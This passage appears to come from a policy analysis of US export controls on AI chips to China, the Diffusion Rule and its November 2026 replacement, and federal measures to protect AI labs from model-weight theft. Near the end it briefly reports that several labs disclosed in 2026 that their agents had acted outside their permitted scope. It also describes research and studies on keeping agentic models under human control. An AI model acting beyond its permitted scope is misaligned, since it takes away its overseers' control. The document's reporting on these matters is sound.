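Figures in IFP's December report support both parts of that comparison. The H200 has 50% more bandwidth than Huawei's Ascend 910C, which puts the 910C at about 3.2 terabytes per second, a fifth below the H20. The H200 has about 32% more processing power than the 910C, which gives the 910C roughly five times the H20's arithmetic speed. A Chinese company with access to both the 910C and the H20 would have had good reason to train models on Huawei's chip and generate text on Nvidia's, if it could get enough Huawei chips and make their software work reliably.

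### From the H20 to the H200

In August 2025 the administration made the H20 licences conditional on receiving 15% of Nvidia's revenue from the sales. In a podcast recorded that month, Miller, Heim and Schneider (2025) discussed why China was publicly playing down its interest in a chip that Washington had banned only in April. By December the US had approved only limited quantities of the H20, according to IFP, and Chinese regulators had banned its import.

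The administration went further on 8 December 2025, when it announced plans to approve the H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the most powerful AI chip ever approved for export to China. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* lists the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and 43% more bandwidth. That is 20% more bandwidth than the H20 and more than six times its arithmetic speed. Anthropic had asked the government to close a gap that let through a chip good at one kind of work, but the government instead approved a chip good at both kinds. It still withheld Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, after Trump declined in November to allow a reduced version for China.

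BIS put the decision into a rule that the Federal Register published on 15 January 2026. Until then officials had presumed that they would refuse such applications, and the rule told them to consider each one individually. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions:

- The exports must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
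- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the quantity sold to US customers for domestic use.
- Chinese buyers must follow export compliance procedures, including screening.
- An independent laboratory in the US must test the chips.

Nvidia's supplier makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China had to enter the US first. The administration charged a 25% tariff when they entered.

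Deliveries lagged far behind licences. By May 2026 about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy H200s but had received none, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August ByteDance and Tencent received chips under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. The Chinese government required most of the licensed chips to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

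The committee released BIS's licensing records on 19 November. From December 2025 through May 2026, the bureau approved 879,000 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips that companies had asked to ship, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). About 272,000 were for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as companies with alleged military ties. Only Tencent was on that list when BIS approved the licences, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. BIS also refused much of what companies requested, and approved only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips Alibaba sought.

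These are approvals, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped". Reuters estimates suggest the number in use is much smaller. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, Reuters reported in November that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s and that about 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission.

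The Hong Kong figure is uncertain. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China, covering the H200 and related chips, in the quarter ending 25 October. Anthropic's submission valued 1,700 H100s at about $40 million, or $23,500 each. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy only about 100,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the Hong Kong stock as sold, or the estimate is too high.

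On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason. Her predecessor, Jensen Huang, the most vocal advocate of the exports, had lost his post the week before. On 16 November the administration had moved to restrict chip sales to foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies remotely, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

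The request succeeded as policy for about three months and then failed. Its purpose was to keep such computing power out of China, and the January 2026 rule allows far more of it than the H20 offered. Commerce was still defending that rule in November. Anthropic's literal request, that the H20 be controlled, was arguably met, since the licence requirement outlasted the July reversal. Decisions in Beijing and at Nvidia, rather than American policy, account for most of the gap between licences and deliveries.

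### Whether sales slow or speed China's self-reliance

Nvidia argues that selling to China keeps the world's developers on American technology. Programmers who write software for Nvidia's chips have a reason to keep buying them, while a Chinese company that switches to Huawei gives Huawei a customer, revenue and a chance to find and fix faults. Nvidia wrote in a post, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn’t stop China’s AI progress*, that the H20 controls "only stifled U.S. economic and technology leadership". Sacks, the President's AI adviser, also argued that shutting Nvidia out would leave the Chinese market to Huawei. Kessler defended the H200 rule in January 2026, saying controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

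Anthropic replied in July 2025 that exports would not divert the Chinese Communist Party from its "quest for self-reliance", and that China would take the chips and build its own industry anyway. IFP predicted something similar in December and added that Beijing could guarantee demand for Huawei through purchasing rules and import restrictions, whatever Washington did.

Beijing's conduct since then mostly supports Anthropic on this point. It banned the H20 after the US had reopened sales, and then restricted imports of the H200, a better chip. In December 2025, McGuire, a former US official at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought Beijing had almost certainly refused the H20 to win access to better chips. The H200 restrictions made that harder to believe, though Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwell.

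China's blocking of American chips is also awkward for Anthropic. Officials who do this to protect domestic producers appear to share Nvidia's belief that the imports would hurt those producers. Nvidia may have been right about the effect of large sales but wrong to assume that Beijing would allow them. Anthropic warned that sales would ease China's chip shortage, but few chips got through, so that effect has been small so far.

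James (2026) concluded in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the chips came too late for Nvidia because domestic products were already taking over the market. Supporters of sales can blame the controls for giving Chinese buyers years to adjust, while supporters of controls can answer that the Chinese government had wanted this outcome all along. The market's shift does not settle the argument, because nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have bought without US restrictions.

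The evidence on Huawei's output is better, and it favors Anthropic. The Commerce Department estimated in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, while Huang put Nvidia's production at four to five million. McGuire doubled the highest public estimate of Huawei's output and still found that its chips would supply about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025 and 2% in 2027. These figures are forecasts, and McGuire and IFP both argue for controls, but the 200,000 estimate comes from the administration that approved the sales. Huawei's share of the Chinese market can also rise despite low output if the whole market is short of chips.

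Nvidia's claim that the controls did not slow China has weaker support. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia amplifies op-ed claiming H20 export ban failed* reports that Nvidia was endorsing an op-ed by Aaron Ginn, co-founder of an AI infrastructure company, who argued that Chinese firms kept making breakthroughs during the H20 pause from April to July 2025. Three months is too short to judge the effect, because Chinese companies already had about a million H20s and models released that summer depended on chips bought earlier. DeepSeek, the usual example of Chinese progress despite the controls, trained largely on Nvidia chips, and its chief executive has said that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips, not money.

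The revenue at stake also turned out to be modest. According to McGuire, China supplied 20 to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. The $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the autumn of 2026 made up about 2.2% of its data center revenue for the quarter. Even if the 25% tariff applied to the full value, the government would have collected about $600 million. IFP had argued in April 2025 that losing Chinese orders would cost Nvidia little, because it could sell every chip it made, and that production for China took capacity from buyers elsewhere. Anthropic's position on the H20, like Nvidia's, was in its own commercial interest, because Anthropic needs large amounts of computing power and competes with Chinese developers.

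Huawei's roadmap offers a later check on these forecasts. The company plans to release the Ascend 960 in the last quarter of 2027. It would be Huawei's first chip to beat the H200 in both processing power and bandwidth.

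## Chip smuggling, model weights and money for enforcement

Anthropic's three other export requests concerned chips that reach China through third countries. A ban on direct sales does little if a trader in Singapore or Malaysia can buy the same chips and pass them on. Two of the requests would have tightened the Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's attempt to close that route, and the third was to increase BIS's funding. Separately from the 30 requests, Anthropic called in general terms for export controls on certain model weights.

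The administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, about two months after receiving Anthropic's submission. It took another 18 months to issue a replacement. The new rule is stricter than the old one for a few countries and looser for many others, and it does not control model weights.

### How the Diffusion Rule worked

BIS released the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips to anywhere in the world, then made exceptions that depended largely on where the buyer was based. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes three tiers:

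- Tier 1 was a group of 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Their companies could install as many chips as they liked within the group.
- Tier 2 was most of the world, from India, Israel and Poland to Yemen. Each country had a cap.
- Tier 3 was the countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS would presume that it should refuse their applications.

A Tier 2 country could import up to the equivalent of 49,901 H100s, worth roughly $1.25 billion, in total through 2027. BIS set the cap as 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power on which one H100 scores about 15,800, so a country could import fewer chips if they were faster. CSIS calculates that 50,000 H100s equal about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 13,200 of its GB300s.

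Large projects could get around the cap in two ways. BIS could double a country's allowance if its government committed to protecting the chips, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). A company could also apply for its own authorisation, and its chips then did not count against the host country's allowance, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). American companies with this authorisation had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the US and no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country.

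### How small orders could add up

Buyers in Tier 2 countries could also order up to 1,699 H100s, or the equivalent, without a licence. They had to notify BIS, but the chips did not count against the cap. Anthropic valued an order of that size at about $40 million and asked the administration to lower the limit, because it thought smugglers would use the exemption.

The table shows what a smuggler could assemble from several of these orders. The last column gives the time the combined chips would need for 10²⁶ calculations, assuming they work as one cluster and reach 40% of the H100's top speed at 16-bit precision. The Diffusion Rule treated that amount of training as the frontier, and it is about ten times the level of GPT-4.

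| Orders | H100s | Cost | Time to 10²⁶ calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,699 | $40 million | 4.7 years |
| 6 | 10,194 | $240 million | 9 months |
| 15 | 25,485 | $600 million | 4 months |
| 30 | 50,970 | $1.2 billion | 2 months |

A single order is little use for training a frontier model. Fifteen orders would provide more chips than the roughly 25,000 older, slower A100s used to train GPT-4, and thirty would exceed a Tier 2 country's cap.

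However, the scheme would have been harder to carry out than Anthropic suggested. In *Securing America's compute advantage*, an April 2025 post, Anthropic warned that people could make "multiple purchases just under this limit". But the limit applied to each final owner for a whole year, as Trade Compliance Resource Hub explains, and orders through distributors did not qualify. Neither the owner nor its parent company could have its headquarters in China. To place thirty orders in a year, a smuggler would have needed thirty owners that appeared unconnected.

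That is still possible, since setting up shell companies is a common smuggling method. The notifications would have given BIS a record of every order, but its staff would still have had to notice that thirty new companies were buying nearly the maximum. Anthropic recommended leaving the new limit to the End-User Review Committee, an existing group of officials from several departments, who would weigh the smuggling risk against the burden on legitimate buyers.

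### Agreements, enforcement money and model weights

Anthropic wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with the US before they hosted more than 50,000 chips from American companies. Such a country would have to align its export controls with America's, take security measures against smuggling to China, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. The Diffusion Rule already offered a larger chip allowance to governments that made commitments, but Anthropic's version would have made an agreement compulsory.

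The proposal did not identify the high-risk countries. Its threshold was also cruder than the rule's, because it counted chips instead of computing power. By CSIS's conversion, 50,000 GB300s have almost four times the computing power of 50,000 H100s, so a country could have stayed below the threshold while building much larger data centers each year.

Anthropic argued that export controls only work if they are enforced. It asked for more funding for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), without specifying an amount, and for an assessment of what the bureau could already do.

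On model weights, the submission recommended "appropriate export restrictions" without specifying which models they should cover. The Diffusion Rule already controlled the weights of closed models (those whose weights are not published) trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Exporters needed a licence to send these weights to users outside the allied countries, and BIS would refuse it by default. The rule also covered some models that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology. These would have been the first export controls on AI model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025).

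A control of this kind governs lawful transfers, such as a developer copying its model to a data center abroad. It does little to stop a thief, who would not apply for a licence. CSIS also pointed out that developers could escape the control by publishing their weights, which gave them an incentive to release models openly, an area where Chinese developers were already strong. The control would have applied to Anthropic once its models passed the threshold, so commercial interest explains this request less easily than it explains the company's requests about chips.

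### Anthropic's comment and Nvidia's reply

Anthropic returned to the subject in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent to the Commerce Department on 29 April. Anthropic asked the administration to keep and strengthen the rule without changing the May deadline. It argued that Chinese companies were stockpiling chips before the deadline and that a pause for revisions would give them more time to do so.

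The comment repeated the March requests with a few changes. Anthropic now suggested that Tier 2 countries with good security could get more chips by signing an agreement. It also wanted the agreements to address *remote access*, in which a customer rents chips in another country's data center and uses them over the internet. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia, for example, can use their computing power without importing them.

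Anthropic supported its case with several smuggling stories that varied widely in significance. The largest involved a $390 million scheme. Anthropic wrote that Singaporean prosecutors alleged local firms had moved servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. That is nearly ten times the value of the largest order allowed without a licence. Another case involved 53,000 chips, worth $12 million in total, that reached China through a South Korean company over three years. They averaged about $226 each, so most could not have been high-end AI chips, which cost around a hundred times as much.

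Nvidia attacked Anthropic's most colorful examples, in which smugglers hid processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed others with live lobsters. *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’* (Nolan, 2025) quotes an Nvidia spokesperson who dismissed the idea that "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" travel this way. Anthropic's own footnotes partly support Nvidia. The baby bump story comes from a 2022 report about a woman with more than 200 Intel processors for ordinary PCs, though the lobster story did involve Nvidia graphics chips. Neither story was invented, but both are poor evidence of how anyone moves racks of AI servers. The Singapore case is much better evidence, and Nvidia did not address it in its statement.

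Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Anthropic replied that national security was bigger than any company's interest. As with the H20, both companies had money at stake. Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the rule would force the American chip industry to retreat from the rest of the world as it had from China. Anthropic noted in its comment that American laboratories were short of chips, and caps on foreign buyers would have left more for them.

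Huang's stronger argument was that Huawei would supply the countries that Nvidia could not. CSIS thought Huawei could not do this in the short term, but worried that in the longer term Tier 2 countries might resent the caps and build AI industries that depended less on Washington. Malaysia had the most to lose from the caps, because its data center capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027.

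### The withdrawal in May 2025

The administration sided with the rule's critics. On 13 May, two days before the deadline, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said officials would not enforce the rule and promised a replacement. The bureau argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The same day, it published guidance for companies on how smugglers divert chips and warned of possible consequences for anyone who let Chinese developers use American chips to train or run models.

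The withdrawal made the request about small orders pointless. Anthropic had wanted the limit on H100 orders without a licence set below 1,700, but a non-Chinese buyer in Malaysia or Singapore could now order any number without one. The withdrawal also ended the control on model weights before that control took effect.

The US could still make agreements with other governments, but it had less to offer, because without a cap they had little reason to accept conditions for a larger allowance. In the Gulf, however, Washington could attach security terms to each licence, because older rules that required licences for about 40 countries still applied to Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). BIS's budget did not depend on the rule, so the request about it was unaffected.

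### What the plan offered instead

Two months later, the White House plan took a different approach to smuggling, relying more on finding diverted chips than on limiting how many left the country. Its first proposal was for the Commerce Department, OSTP and the National Security Council to explore using *location verification*, features that show whether a chip is in a country of concern.

The plan does not specify a method, but one approach measures how long signals take to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip returns it with a digital signature, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. A smuggler can block the reply, but a missing reply would be a reason to investigate.

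Location verification would help with shipments that end up in China, but not with remote access, because a Chinese company can rent a chip that stays in Malaysia, where it is supposed to be. Remote access was a large gap. CSIS expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia by 2027, more than a sixth of the country's projected total.

The plan's other proposals were:

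- a joint effort by the Commerce Department and the intelligence community to track where smugglers divert chips;
- more *end-use monitoring*, in which officials check that a buyer still has the chips and uses them as promised, especially in high-risk countries where BIS has no export control officer;
- new controls on components of chipmaking machines, since the US and its allies controlled the major machines but not many of the parts;
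- pressure on allies to adopt American controls and not sell China what American companies may not. The White House suggested secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology.

The last of these comes closest to Anthropic's request for agreements, because both are meant to align other countries' export controls with America's. However, the plan addresses allies, while Anthropic was concerned with countries where smuggling was likely. The plan also doesn't make any country's access to chips depend on signing an agreement. The request therefore counts as changed.

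The plan doesn't adopt Anthropic's recommendation to increase BIS's funding, although it would give the Commerce Department more monitoring, more analysis and new controls to administer, all of which take staff. It also doesn't mention export controls for model weights. It mentions common controls with allies for the AI "tech stack", a term it uses elsewhere to include models, but doesn't propose restricting any models.

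### Selling American AI abroad

The administration also wanted to export far more American AI. The plan recommends a Commerce Department program to export complete packages of hardware, models, software and applications to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". The reasoning, which resembles Huang's, is that countries that cannot buy from America will buy from its rivals.

Trump ordered the program on the day the plan appeared, and the department launched it on 21 October 2025, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. Groups of companies could submit proposals from 1 April to 30 June 2026, and the call in the Federal Register (2026) set a target of deciding on each complete proposal within 60 days. Successful groups get faster export licence reviews and priority for federal credit, according to Mondaq's *US Launches Call for Proposals for American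 AI Exports Program*. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Ties AI Exports Standards Financing to New Global Strategies* reports that the Export-Import Bank, the International Development Finance Corporation and other lenders have also started programs for countries that want to buy.

This does not necessarily conflict with export controls. The plan requires the deals to meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards", and a buyer who depends on American financing and support has a reason to comply. But the plan does not list those requirements or ask the buyer's government to sign an agreement against smuggling. Faster licence reviews also leave BIS less time to examine each customer, and each new data center abroad adds a site to inspect.

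Democratic Senator Warren and Republican Senator Rounds wanted firmer conditions. They asked the administration to include strong security safeguards for overseas data centers in the replacement rule and to keep the incentives for companies to locate most of the computing power that trains frontier models in the US.

### The replacement rule of November 2026

BIS released the replacement on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the replacement formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, the exception for small orders and the company authorisations. Those authorisations were conditional on limits to how much computing power American companies could place abroad, so rescinding them also removed the incentives that Warren and Rounds wanted to keep.

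The new rule mainly covers remote access. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it provides, or intends to provide, more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies based in China or another embargoed country. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centers that already provide more than this to such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS will judge applications case by case, so it may approve some.

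A buyer could still get around the rule by dividing a large purchase into small ones. Capacity at linked data centers is counted together, but a Chinese company might rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites. This would be much less useful for training a large model, which requires fast connections between chips, than for running a finished one.

The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS cited the risk of diversion and exempted qualifying American companies, subject to reporting. For other buyers in those countries, the rule is stricter than Anthropic requested, because even one advanced chip needs a licence. By contrast, India, Poland and Switzerland, which were all in Tier 2, have no cap or general licence requirement.

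Anthropic had warned in April 2025 that delay would give China time to smuggle chips through third countries. The choice of these five countries suggests the administration came to share at least part of that concern, after 18 months in which most buyers there had needed no licence. The focus on remote access also matches a point in Anthropic's April comment that was in neither its March submission nor the plan.

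The new rule does not require any country to sign an agreement. BIS will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions. Anthropic had proposed a bargain with governments rather than a threat of this kind. Separate terms for the UAE require a licence unless the US has approved every entity in the transaction in advance, so chip security there depends mainly on vetting particular companies.

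The rule may not last. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), this suggests disagreement within the government. BIS had advised that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power. It had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress to regulate the practice. A data center operator could use that history to challenge the rule in court.

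Enforcement will be demanding in any case, because officials must find out who owns a data center's customers, which sites are linked and how much capacity each customer uses, in countries where the operator may have no other dealings with the US. This makes the case for more BIS funding stronger than when Anthropic made it.

| Request | Counterpart in the plan | Verdict on the plan | Government action by early December 2026 |
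|---|---|---|---|
| Require agreements before high-risk countries host more than 50,000 US chips | Pressure on allies to adopt US export controls, and unspecified security terms for AI export packages | Changed | Not carried out as requested: licences for five countries with a diversion risk and for the UAE, with no duty on governments to sign |
| Lower the limit of 1,700 H100s for orders without a licence | None | Ignored | Overtaken: the limit went with the Diffusion Rule, and most buyers in the five countries now need a licence for any number of advanced chips |
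| Increase BIS funding for enforcement | More enforcement work, with no money | Ignored | More work again under the November rule, which provides no funding; the budget is up to Congress |
| Control certain model weights (general call, outside the 30 requests) | None | Ignored | Reversed: BIS never enforced the existing control and formally removed it in November 2026 |

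## Protecting AI laboratories from theft and espionage

Export controls on model weights do little to prevent theft. Anthropic addressed theft under its third heading, laboratory security, which has eight requests, more than any other heading. In the plan, the White House adopted one, changed three and ignored four. Since then, the government has acted most publicly against a different kind of copying, in which Chinese companies train their models on answers from American models.

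### What a thief would gain

Anthropic argued that export controls make American models more attractive to thieves, because stealing a model is a way around the limits on chips.

Copying a model takes far less time and hardware than training it. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations occupies about $600 million worth of H100 chips for four months, but the resulting model is stored as a file. If the model has a trillion weights of one byte each, the file is 1,000 GB, and a connection of one gigabit per second can copy it in a little over two hours. Eleven H20 chips have enough memory to hold it.

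The thief would still need chips to use the model. A few dozen might be enough for a small team of hackers or intelligence analysts, but a company selling the model to millions of people would need many thousands. Theft therefore undermines export controls most for military and intelligence uses, which worry US officials most. The thief would get only one model, without the staff and methods that produced it. Developers replace their best models every few months, so a stolen copy would soon lose its commercial lead, though it would keep any dangerous capabilities.

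Anthropic did not cite any theft of a frontier model's weights. Its argument depends on the value of the weights and the resources of the likely thieves.

### Intelligence, warnings and clearances

Four of the requests concern what laboratories and intelligence agencies tell each other. The White House adopted one of them, which was to make adversaries' AI development a top priority for intelligence collection and analysis in order to provide early warning and support export controls. The White House plan recommends that agencies "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" with possible national security implications. It assigns this work to the intelligence community, the Energy Department, CAISI, OSTP and the National Security Council. The recommendation appears under a heading on AI adoption and does not make the subject a top priority, but the action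 and purpose are essentially those Anthropic proposed.

Anthropic also wanted classified and unclassified channels through which AI laboratories and intelligence agencies could exchange warnings. It based them on Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs), through which companies in a sector such as finance or water share reports of cyberattacks with each other and the government. The laboratories' channels would also carry reports of AI models being misused, especially by foreign actors.

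This request counts as changed because the plan includes an AI-ISAC but gives it a different purpose. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director, and it would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure sectors. A power company might learn about a new AI-assisted attack this way, for example. The plan neither names an intelligence agency as a partner nor provides a classified channel, so a laboratory would be less likely to hear that a foreign intelligence service was targeting its engineers.

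Anthropic also asked for systematic collaboration to monitor adversaries' capabilities, including with the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The plan instead recommends that defense, homeland security and intelligence officials work with leading developers to help them protect their technology, and it leaves out the allies. It goes further than Anthropic in one respect by naming insider threats, which appear in none of Anthropic's eight requests. An employee with legitimate access may be able to copy model weights without breaking into anything.

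The plan contains nothing like the fourth request, which was for faster security clearances for people in industry. Officials cannot show a classified warning to an engineer who lacks a clearance, so a classified channel helps little until each laboratory has cleared staff who have the authority to act on the warnings. The omission is surprising because the request was modest and needed no new institution.

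### Security standards for data centers

Anthropic asked for NIST to develop new cyber and physical security standards for the clusters of chips that train and run AI models. The plan recommends new technical standards for high-security AI data centers, which must withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". The request counts as changed because these standards are for military and intelligence use, and NIST shares the lead with the Pentagon, the intelligence community and the National Security Council.

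The narrower scope leaves a large gap because a thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, and the developer has copies where it trained the model and wherever it runs the model for customers. A standard for the Pentagon's data centers protects the Pentagon's copy but does not cover the developer's own training cluster.

The plan's standards only indirectly address Anthropic's concern, which was the theft of frontier models from the companies that make them. There is still a case for starting with government sites, because defending a building against a foreign intelligence service is expensive, and requiring it of every commercial data center would slow the construction that the administration wanted to speed up. Developers could also apply the standards voluntarily.

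### Confidential computing

Anthropic also wanted NIST to write technical standards for *confidential computing*, which keeps data and model weights encrypted in memory while a computer is using them. Computers commonly encrypt files in storage and during transfer, but decrypt them in memory to work on them. At that point a dishonest administrator, or a hacker who has taken over the operating system, can copy them. Confidential computing decrypts them only inside the processor.

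Suppose a developer wants to run its model in a data center that another company owns. A typical system works like this:

1. The chip sets aside a protected area of memory and encrypts it with a key that never leaves the chip.
2. It loads the program that will run the model and calculates a digital fingerprint of that program.
3. It signs the fingerprint with a second secret key, which the manufacturer can vouch for, and sends the result to the developer.
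4. The developer checks the signature and the fingerprint. If both are correct, a genuine chip is running the approved program. Engineers call this check *attestation*.
5. The developer releases the key that unlocks the weights, and the chip decrypts them only inside the protected area.

The data center's staff can then operate the machine without access to the readable weights, and the same method can hide users' questions from the staff. But a flaw in the chip or the approved program can still expose the weights, and an attacker with physical access may also learn secrets by measuring the chip's power use or timing.

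A standard would turn this general method into requirements that a buyer could check. It would specify which attackers the system has to resist, for example whether they can open the server and attach equipment to it. It would set rules for encryption and key storage, and a common format for attestation so that a developer could check chips from several manufacturers in the same way. It would also need a procedure for withdrawing trust from chips after someone finds a flaw. Because large models run on many chips at once, the standard would have to protect the connections between chips as well as the memory of each.

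The plan does not mention confidential computing, so this request counts as ignored. It does recommend classified computing environments, but those protect data mainly by restricting who can reach the machines. Confidential computing is most useful when the owner of the weights cannot fully trust the people running the machines, as in a rented commercial data center.

### Security as a condition of government contracts

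Standards of this kind are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them. Anthropic wanted the government, as a customer, to encourage better security by setting procurement requirements for AI systems that support federal work. A laboratory that already protected its weights well would then have an advantage in winning contracts. Like compulsory testing, these requirements might also favor large companies, including Anthropic.

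The White House plan uses government purchasing power to impose a new condition on developers of frontier language models, but that condition is ideological neutrality. It does not cover how well they protect their model weights, so this request also counts as ignored.

### The study of highly agentic models

An *agentic* model carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Anthropic asked that the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence study what advanced security requirements might become appropriate for highly agentic models. The study would also have covered how to keep control of the model itself, while most of Anthropic's other requests were about keeping outsiders away from a model.

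The plan's closest measure is a research program under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) describes the program's three subjects as interpretability (understanding how AI systems work), control (keeping them under human control), and robustness (withstanding attacks by adversaries). The plan also prioritizes these subjects in the national AI research strategy and proposes a hackathon to test systems for weaknesses.

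The request counts as ignored because the White House's research program would not replace the study. The research could produce methods that help a laboratory supervise its agents, but the study was supposed to work out requirements, such as how much access an agent may have to the laboratory's own computers and which safeguards must be in place first. The White House justified its program mainly by the difficulty of using unpredictable AI in defense and other work where lives are at stake.

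In 2026 several laboratories, including OpenAI, disclosed that their agents had acted outside their permitted scope (CNA, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*). Anthropic had treated this as a question for the future, but it became a practical one within about a year of the plan. A study alone might not have prevented these incidents, since it would have bound nobody, but it could have given officials and laboratories an initial set of requirements. Instead the government issued voluntary guidance in October 2026. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes it as the most detailed federal advice so far on securing the environments in which developers test models.

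### The missing center

The AI-ISAC had still not been set up by February 2026. Nick Andersen, then head of cybersecurity at CISA, the Homeland Security agency responsible for the center, told reporters that a "pre-decisional memo" was moving through government and that he knew of no timeline. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026), officials were weighing how to divide leadership between government and industry and wanted to avoid duplicating private efforts.

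Andersen's description was closer to Anthropic's request than the plan's wording was. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the center was meant to improve the AI industry's ties with the government, and would probably help AI companies exchange threat information and brief officials on threats. It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an infrastructure sector. There is no public sign that the government has launched it since. A private body in Florida has used the same name since October 2025 (EIN Presswire, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center*, 2025), but it is not the center in the plan.

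CISA's weakness may be part of the explanation. In May 2026, an industry source complained to Axios that the agency lacked resources and leadership (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). Andersen had become its acting director by September. In November, Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) reported that CISA was conspicuously missing from the administration's new AI group, and that experts thought its absence could hamper work with infrastructure operators.

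It also remained unsettled whether AI companies count as critical infrastructure in their own right. An August report covered by Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, urged the government to give them that status, with CISA as lead agency, which would open a range of federal security services to the industry. The law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December 2026, which gave their lawyers another reason for caution.

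The government did set up a different channel under the June executive order. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon jointly manage. It collects reports of software flaws that AI systems have found, checks them and speeds up repairs. This helps anyone who runs the software, including AI laboratories, but the clearinghouse does not tell laboratories who is trying to steal their models.

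### The June 2026 memorandum

The administration came much closer to Anthropic's position on 5 June 2026, when Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* reports that the memorandum directs the Defense Secretary, the head of the NSA and other officials to develop protocols with "willing private-sector companies" for protecting frontier models against theft and copying. It also tells agencies such as the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to maintain close partnerships with the AI industry, and to work with companies on the physical and digital security of data centers. Earlier that year, Iranian drones had cut power to Amazon data centers in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

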